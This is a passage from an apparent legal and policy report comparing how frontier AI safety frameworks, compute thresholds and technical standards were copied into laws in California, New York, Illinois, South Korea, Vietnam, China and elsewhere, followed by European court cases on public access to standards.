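| Illinois | The same, plus auditing standards | Duty to disclose, with a yearly outside audit |
| Montana | External standards, for AI in critical infrastructure | Duty to consider |
| Texas | The latest NIST profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework | Narrow safe harbour |
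| Colorado (2024 act) | The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | Mandatory, plus a safe harbour |

### California's duty to describe

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) calls it a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, such as the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its security for unreleased models.

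The first topic the framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" them, which assumes that it has. Fryc reads it as a duty to disclose whether and how far the company incorporates them. The word "approaches" fits Fryc's reading better, so a developer could probably comply by explaining that it found no suitable standard.

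The description can still become binding, because a developer must comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to do 200 hours of expert testing under the 2026 edition of Standard T. If it stops at 50 hours, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though no legislator mentioned Standard T. A developer that promises only to "consider relevant standards" faces almost no risk of a penalty. The first developer can also lower its promise to 50 hours, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

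### What "industry-consensus best practices" can mean

SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name anyone to decide what qualifies. Unlike the federal policy on consensus standards, it doesn't require that people outside the industry be able to take part in developing them.

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are obvious candidates for the "national" and "international" standards, but neither contains a test for dangerous capabilities, so developers have little to draw on for that subject except each other's practices. The law requires a framework to describe how it incorporates industry best practices. The legislature identified only one in its findings, "the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks," which it declared the major developers had already established. This leaves companies largely free to define their own benchmark.

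One advantage of the vagueness is that if ISO publishes a method for testing dangerous capabilities, developers will have to address it in their frameworks without lawmakers having to amend the law. The constitutional objection to undated references is weak here because developers may decline to follow the standard.

California is more cautious about the definitions that decide which companies the law covers. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them to reflect technical developments and "widely accepted national and international standards". Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the final version, the recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, so a new international threshold for training compute would not change California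 law by itself.

The argument for asking so little is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to delay a mandatory standard, but disclosure rules will help produce one only if developers publish enough detail for outsiders to compare.

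### How the text moved from state to state

New York's legislature had passed a different bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It required a "safety and security protocol" specifying protections against critical harm and describing testing procedures. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, following pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a weaker text and signed the act on 19 December 2025. Hochul said that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark". The amended act replaced the protocol with California's "frontier AI framework", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

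Much of the rest of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also came from California. It has the same ten topics and the same definition of catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The legislative findings match too, with small edits such as changing California's call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

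New York edited the provision on outside standards, so a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" incorporating them. The change of verb probably means little, but "in detail" would make it easier for the attorney general to challenge a framework that dealt with standards in one sentence.

Illinois followed in 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's wording on standards but New York's reporting deadline and penalties:

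| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
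| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory template. The template spread by copying rather than by reference, so later changes to California's law will not alter the laws of New York or Illinois.

Two other bills, both before the Illinois General Assembly, copied California's law even more plainly. One repeated its findings almost word for word. The other, listed as the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), took the law's title and changed "CalCompute", the name of California's planned public computing cluster, to "ILCompute". It went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.

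Legislators sometimes strengthened the duty when they copied it. Fryc found bills that would require developers to implement a framework incorporating outside standards, instead of only describing their approach. Bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska would add a child protection plan and cover chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. None of the frontier bills names NIST or ISO.

The clearest borrowing from abroad is in a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would shield a developer from liability for mass casualties or $1 billion in damage unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report on each model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI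 Act, the basis for the GPAI Code. The bill does not specify a date or edition of those requirements, so an EU revision could change the conditions for a defence in Illinois. The act that Illinois passed in July recognises only federal documents as substitutes for its own rules.

### What the Illinois auditors must check

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

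The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established set of rules on matters such as planning, evidence and independence, but the act does not specify whether it means those rules. Even if it does, they would cover how to examine a developer's records, not how many hours of testing a model needs.

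Auditors in Illinois will check each developer mostly against commitments the developer wrote itself. The act's section on frameworks requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section. Each developer's framework is different, whereas an accountant can check any listed company in Europe against the same IFRS text. An auditor can count the hours if a developer promised 200 hours of testing under Standard T, but has little to measure if the developer promised only "appropriate testing".

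The audit still adds a check that California and New York lack, and it would make it harder for a company to hide that it kept its promises only on paper. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

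The audits do not begin until 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay should give people time to build the necessary expertise. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Auditors who examine several developers will want common criteria, so the law may create demand for a proper standard.

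### Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a 2025 law, refers to a standard by name. It bans a few uses of AI, such as developing a system with the aim of inciting suicide or crime, and sets penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected.

The law's protection for companies that comply with NIST's guidance is narrower than Fryc and others describe. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback from others or adversarial testing, and testing counts even if the company follows no framework. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A company that follows NIST's profile but learns of the violation from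 the attorney general gets no protection from this clause.

The words "most recent version" make this an undated reference, so NIST can change the conditions of the Texas defence by revising its profile. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework. If NIST removed them from the profile too, the Texas defence would change without a vote by the state legislature.

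Colorado went furthest with its 2024 act, which required businesses that use high-risk AI to have a risk management programme aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Following one of these also gave a company a defence if the attorney general sued. Colorado's AI Policy Working Group later proposed a revision that removed every mention of outside standards, according to Fryc.

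Bills in other states follow both models. Those in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would create a Texas-style safe harbour against product liability suits. A Washington bill would presume that a company complies if it follows the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, much as EU law does for harmonised standards. Most of these bills do not specify who decides whether a framework is "recognised", though a New York bill would let the attorney general designate standards.

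### Standards as evidence in court

Even without a statute, American courts can use a voluntary standard in negligence cases as evidence of what careful people in the field do.

Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina case about a nine-year-old who was hurt on a school's monkey bars. The trial judge excluded the Consumer Product Safety Commission's playground guidelines and ASTM's standards because the school district had never adopted them. In 2000 an appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that evidence of industry standards is often "highly probative". In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida also admitted advisory guidelines but called them "not conclusive".

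Following the custom of an industry is not a complete defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take an obvious precaution. The reasoning suits frontier AI well, since a handful of companies set the industry's custom.

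In strict liability cases, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. Most states let the manufacturer show that the product met industry standards, but some do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.*, a Pennsylvania carpenter fell through a mobile scaffold. The court did not let the manufacturer tell the jury that the scaffold met industry and government standards, and the jury awarded $2.5 million.

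Compliance has also failed to protect companies from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Fryc gives three examples:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the company had met industry standards but resisted a safer design because of its cost. A Georgia court accepted that this could justify punitive damages, though it ordered a new trial on other grounds.
- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan's seat collapsed backwards in a crash and killed a baby. The company knew of the danger and had neither warned customers nor fixed the seats. Tennessee's highest court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages.
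- In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Ford* (1995), the company had followed industry standards but knowingly endangered people.

A frontier developer could end up in the same position as DaimlerChrysler if its tests show that a safeguard often fails and it releases the model anyway because its framework permits that. Complying with the framework would help its defence, but the test results would be evidence that it knew of the danger. The New York and Illinois acts do not remove this risk. They create no right for private citizens to sue over violations, but both leave duties and remedies under other law intact.

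Fryc argues that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases, but the rulings it cites on standards of care concern playgrounds, ships, vehicles and other ordinary products. Those rulings show that a court would probably admit the NIST framework as evidence, but not how much weight a jury would give it. Plaintiffs in several chatbot lawsuits now argue that the chatbot was a defective product, so courts may soon have to decide how such frameworks apply to AI.

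### The federal government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

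An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls this a de facto licensing system. The description is partly fair, because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. But unlike an ordinary licence, the arrangement has no published criteria that a developer could meet to be sure of release. In November, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Other legislators cannot refer to a text they cannot read, so the framework is unlikely to spread as the NIST publications have.

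Under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but if it fails to comply, it violates state law, even if the document is only guidance. In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal document also requires independent audits. A federal document that only provided for access to models before release would not qualify in any of the three states.

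Opponents of state regulation have tried to override these laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. According to the Springfield Business Journal, when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

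If Congress acts, it can displace the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that preempts it. California, Illinois and Texas in turn bar local governments from adding their own AI rules in the areas the state laws cover.

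## Which frontier AI safety norms have entered the law of other countries?

New York and Illinois plainly copied California's frontier AI law, down to its list of topics. Copying between countries is harder to see because legislators translate and summarise the text and rarely name the laws they copy. South Korea is the clearest case of a country making a foreign frontier AI norm binding. Vietnam borrowed much more from the EU but dropped the part on frontier models before passing its law.

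### How to recognise borrowing

Two countries can write similar rules without either copying the other, because anyone who regulates a dangerous technology is likely to think of requiring risk assessments and accident reports, as aviation authorities did decades ago. Evidence of borrowing comes from matching text, stated sources and timing, each of which can be misleading.

Matching text is the most convincing evidence of copying when the shared detail is arbitrary. California's SB 53 covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the same words. Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen that number and phrase independently.

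Two laws can also have matching text because both drew on the same earlier source. The English translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by VGP, the government's news portal, defines an AI system almost exactly as the EU's AI Act does, with the same "explicit or implicit objectives" and the same list of outputs ("predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions"). The EU took its definition from the OECD, so Vietnam could have used either source.

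Vietnam's AI law defines artificial intelligence as the electronic execution of human abilities, namely learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. South Korea's law lists the same five abilities in the same order (Eichen, 2026, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Korea promulgated its law almost 11 months before Vietnam passed its own, so Vietnamese drafters probably used the Korean text or something derived from it.

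A citation to a foreign rule is good evidence that officials knew of it, but they may have added the citation afterwards to make their own choice look normal. A law that came before its supposed source cannot have borrowed from it, but a later law may still be independent.

### How two numbers travelled

Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 training operations until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. Developers of models above that threshold had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

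By then, California legislators had used the number in SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024. They kept it in SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois then adopted it along with the rest of California's template. The number was originally a placeholder in a federal order that is no longer in force, and it now determines which companies the three states regulate.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^25 operations, came out of the final negotiations on the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after Biden's order. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold covered the strongest model then on the market. No known model had reached the American threshold.

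A developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore three times over the EU's threshold but at less than a third of the American one:

| Jurisdiction | What decides coverage | A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 operations | Covered, unless the provider shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
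| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations and two other conditions | Not covered |
| Vietnam | The risk of the particular use | No duties for the model, but possibly for products built on it |
| Brazil (bill) | A preliminary risk assessment | Would need an assessment if the bill passed |
| Japan, UK | No frontier AI threshold | No binding frontier duties |
| China | Whether the public can use the service | The provider must register, whatever the compute |

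A model can come under California's law after its first training run, because the state also counts the computing power that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If the developer spent another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model.

### South Korea took the American number

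South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage risks but leaves the threshold for which models are covered to a decree.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, says the 10^26 threshold reflects overseas regulatory trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An annex lists both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, so the ministry knew both numbers and chose the one that covers fewer models.

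Korea cannot have first taken the number from California's finished law, because the ministry's September draft already contained the number and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes that draft. The number more likely came from Biden's order, directly or through the California bills that repeated it, though the ministry does not name the order.

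Korea copied the compute threshold into its own decree without referring to any American document, so a change to California's law would not affect Korea's. Korea also narrowed the rule, which under Biden's order depended on compute alone. A model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on basic rights, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from a Korean law firm.

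The duties go further than the American order's reporting requirement. Eichen, drawing on the decree and the ministry's guidelines, describes a risk management programme that covers a model's whole life. People outside the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the developer must update its assessments every quarter. The developer must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, explain its initial response within seven days and report the resolution within 15 days. It must also send the ministry documents on its safety measures within three months of determining that a model is covered.

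The guidelines' one-third threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model may come from Europe. Such a company can take on the developer's duties if, for example, it retrains at least a third of the model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use a third, but of the computing power used to train the original model. A third is a natural fraction to choose, so this match is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the match on 10^26.

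Korea gives foreign documents direct weight only in its rules on AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and loans, not frontier models. Under these rules, companies must make an effort to assess effects on basic rights, and they may reuse an assessment they made for the EU's AI Act or their ISO/IEC 42001 paperwork.

So far the frontier duties have had little practical effect. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria when the act took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 took several times 10^26 operations, so the government presumably either doubted such estimates or relied on the other two conditions to exclude the model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

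### Vietnam copied the EU but left out frontier models

Vietnam published a draft AI law in September 2025 with special duties for general-purpose models. Providers of models that posed systemic risk would have had to carry out adversarial testing, protect the models against attack and report incidents. IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025), an article by two lawyers in Vietnam, describes these provisions as drawing heavily on EU concepts. They resembled Article 55 of the EU AI Act so closely that they are unlikely to have been written independently.

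*Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reports that by late November a new draft had cut the obligations for general-purpose models. The law that the National Assembly passed on 10 December contains no such obligations and mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help to build.

Vietnam's law kept the rest of the EU's structure. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The drafters reduced the original four tiers to three and moved the worst uses into a list of prohibited acts. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* (2026) calls the law a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect. That is a fair description of the rules for high-risk systems, but Vietnam considered the European rules for frontier models and rejected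 them within three months.

A later government decision, which took effect in August 2026, lists 46 AI systems, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, but only some need an outside certifier.

International standards have a modest role. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reports that the decree accepts equivalent international standards for technical documentation. The same firm's *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development framework* (2026) reports that Vietnam is also turning international AI standards into national ones, which remain voluntary unless a law or technical regulation incorporates them. If ISO published a method for testing dangerous capabilities, Vietnam could make it binding this way without writing its own.

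### Brazil, Japan and the UK

Brazil's bill also follows the EU in sorting AI by risk. The Senate's version would make developers of general-purpose models check for systemic risk before release, but unlike the AI Act it sets no compute threshold. The senator in charge softened the duties for high-risk uses on 28 November 2024, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), and the Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

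Brazil's AI bill has since stalled. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), from a Brazilian law firm, reports that the Chamber of Deputies did not hold the vote planned for 27 May 2026 and had set no new date by August. If the Chamber makes significant changes, the bill must go back to the Senate. Brazil has therefore not given legal force to the European idea it borrowed.

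Japan passed an AI promotion act in May 2025 with no penalties and no special duties for frontier developers. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and issue advice. The only link to foreign norms is Article 13, which requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. That resembles the duty to consider a standard, except that it binds officials instead of companies. In early 2024 a team from the governing party had proposed binding duties for designated developers, including safety testing, but the government chose a lighter law.

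The UK has put no frontier AI norm into legislation. In July 2024 the new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. The UK has had influence in other ways, such as through the Seoul commitments, which it arranged with South Korea, and its AI security code, which became a European standard.

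### China's route from technical document to binding rule

China uses registration to give force to a voluntary document. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. The measures give little detail on how to assess security.

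In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements in a technical document, TC260-003. It lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as undermining state power, discrimination and infringing other people's rights. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 from it for each test, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

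The document was not a law, and the interim measures do not name it. But a company had to submit an assessment to launch its service, and the document specified what to assess. A company that ignored the 90 per cent figure was unlikely to get its service registered. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

China then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is still formally voluntary. American agencies can do something similar by naming a standard in guidance, the practice Bremer criticised, but a Chinese company that departs from the guidance may be unable to launch.

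The binding part barely covers frontier risks. TC260-003 recommended that companies watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

Chinese documents that do cover frontier risks draw openly on foreign work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a risk management framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The dangers it lists, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, overlap heavily with those listed by Western developers. Seventeen Chinese companies had made safety commitments in December 2024, seven months after the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed commitments at the Seoul summit. All of these documents are voluntary.

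Foreign governments show much less sign of copying China. Vietnam's law bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security, which would suit Chinese regulators, but the wording is Vietnam's own and its 2018 cybersecurity law already contained similar bans. Chinese rules do have effects abroad through the models themselves. DeepSeek's downloadable models can avoid or slant answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, even when run on a computer in another country.

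### Voluntary international channels

Several international schemes could supply legislators with a common text. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI the day Biden signed the 2023 order. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire through which companies report how they follow the code, and that April it published the first reports, from about 20 organisations. Nobody audits the answers. A legislature could make the questionnaire compulsory, since it is public and the same for everyone, but this would only require companies to disclose their practices.

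The network of government AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the EU. Members have jointly tested the same models and found that small choices, such as how to translate a question or grade an answer, change the results. A testing standard would need this groundwork, but the network issues no standards. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

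The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI has come closest to a frontier safety standard with its series on testing, which includes a project on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A red-teaming standard would describe a test method, like the standard for testing metal by stretching it. The subcommittee has not specified in any publication which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

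Political declarations add little legal weight. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) finds a strong commitment to compatible rules in the Seoul Declaration, which the EU and ten countries signed in May 2024, but lists fragmented regulation and the lack of global coordination among the remaining barriers. Japan and South Korea, both signatories, legislated within about a year, but only South Korea created duties for frontier AI.

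### One company framework for several laws

A norm can also spread without foreign legislation if a developer uses one safety framework everywhere. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said the document was meant to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary commitment.

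A single document is feasible because the laws cover similar topics. Under both California law and the EU's GPAI Code, a developer explains which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it protects the model from theft. The rules differ mostly in deadlines and paperwork. A developer that wanted one incident procedure worldwide would have to meet South Korea's 24-hour deadline, because the usual deadlines in the American state laws and the Code are longer. It would also need to assess risks every quarter for Korea, while the Code normally calls for updates every six months.

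If a developer did this, a Japanese user would benefit from European and Korean rules that Japan never adopted. It is hard to know how often this happens, since companies seldom publish which tests they run only because a law requires them. Authorities do not accept each other's filings. The AI Office receives an unredacted framework, California's public gets one that may be redacted, and the Korean ministry wants its own documents. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching in Korea, which suggests it does not expect their US paperwork to be enough.

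The direction of influence is also uncertain, because the leading developers published their frameworks before any of these laws took effect. When one company document satisfies several governments, it may be because they all copied the companies.

### The evidence against diffusion

The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations has spread further than any other number, but the rules attached to it differ. In the United States, crossing it triggered a report to the federal government. In California, it triggers a requirement to publish a framework. In Korea, it is one of three conditions, and no model was thought to meet all three. Legislators need some number to separate large developers from small ones, and using an existing one avoids a debate over what it should be. Korea's use of the threshold therefore does not show that it accepted American ideas about how to make a model safe.

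Other countries have adopted the EU's frontier rules less widely than its rules for high-risk systems. Korea considered the EU's threshold but chose a higher one, while Vietnam included European duties in a draft and then deleted them. These decisions are stronger evidence than silence would be, because officials in both countries knew the European text. They are also consistent with learning, since a government that studies a foreign rule may sensibly decide that it does not need it. A country with no frontier developer has little to gain from supervising one that the EU already supervises.

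Other similarities have domestic explanations. In August 2026, ten Korean legislators proposed letting the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security. According to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, the legislators justified the bill by citing new threats from powerful models and gaps in Korean law, not a foreign rule. The bill was one of nine amendments proposed in about six weeks.

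However, the laws are very new. The Commission gained its powers to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so other governments have had almost no results to learn from. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, reports that Australia's government, which decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws, is now pursuing legislation that would require risk assessments and incident reports. The article presents the change as following the EU and American states. South Korea has decided to amend its AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026), published in November. Korea's training compute threshold is set by decree, so the government could lower it to the EU's 10^25 operations without asking the National Assembly.

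## Who writes the standards that become law, and who can read them?

South Korea put the 10^26 threshold in its own decree, where any developer can read it. When a law refers to a standard instead, its readers need a separate document, which often belongs to a private organisation that charges for copies. Campaigners who wanted to read four European standards on children's toys faced a price of nearly €1,200, according to CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024).

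Standards bodies charge for their standards because sales fund much of their work. Employers usually cover the time of the experts who draft a standard, but the standards body pays its own staff, runs the meetings and keeps the text up to date. ASTM, which wrote the crib standard, gets roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from selling standards, according to the legal news site LawNext. But a crib maker that departs from ASTM's text breaks the law, and people have a strong claim to read the law without paying for it. Courts in Europe and the United States have increasingly sided with readers, though recent rulings have mostly avoided deciding whether standards lose their copyright.

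### The European cases

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings had cracked. James Elliott Construction, which built it, spent about €1.55 million on repairs and blamed pyrite, a mineral that can swell, in crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The dispute depended partly on an Irish version of a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard. In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. However, the standard did not dictate how an Irish court should decide a contract dispute between two companies, and the Court of Justice was not asked who should be able to read it.

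The court also emphasised that the European Commission must monitor the drafting of these standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, what it had changed as a result. It now cites harmonised standards in the legislative series of the Official Journal, and its officials have guidance on what to verify before citation. These checks probably add to the citation delays that the standards bodies complain about.

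The second case was about the toy standards. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for copies. The Commission refused, and in 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024).

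The ruling concerned documents that the Commission holds and did not change copyright. CEN and CENELEC concluded that they could still stop people from republishing their standards. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (2024) reports that the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because national standards bodies could hardly keep selling what the Commission had to give away.

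The third case was about cigarette smoke. An EU directive limits how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide a cigarette may emit, and it requires laboratories to measure them with ISO methods that the EU has never published. Many filters have tiny holes that dilute the smoke with air. Smokers cover some of these holes with their fingers and lips, but the ISO method leaves them open, so its readings can be lower than what a smoker inhales. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the Dutch product safety authority to make sure cigarettes complied with the limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court.

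In its first ruling on the case, in 2022, the Court of Justice held that compulsory ISO standards bind the public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal, as Kanevskaia (2024) recounts in *Is it really all about the money?* It also rejected an argument that the directive was invalid because tobacco companies had helped write the ISO standards. A Rotterdam court then decided that the ISO method did not bind the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive. The authority and several tobacco companies appealed, and the case returned to the Court of Justice.

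On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber of 15 judges, gave each side part of what it wanted. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation must have free access to the ISO standards to check that cigarettes comply, and the EU must bear the cost, even where someone owns the rights to the text. But the foundation had seen the standards, so the operative part of the judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), bars people in that position from demanding a different method on the ground that the EU never published the official one.

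Clarke-Williams (2026) wrote in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to make many standards free. The number is uncertain because the directive made the ISO methods compulsory and aimed to protect health, and a court could rule differently on a standard that a law only recommends. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment because it again left copyright untouched.

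### ISO and IEC sue the Commission

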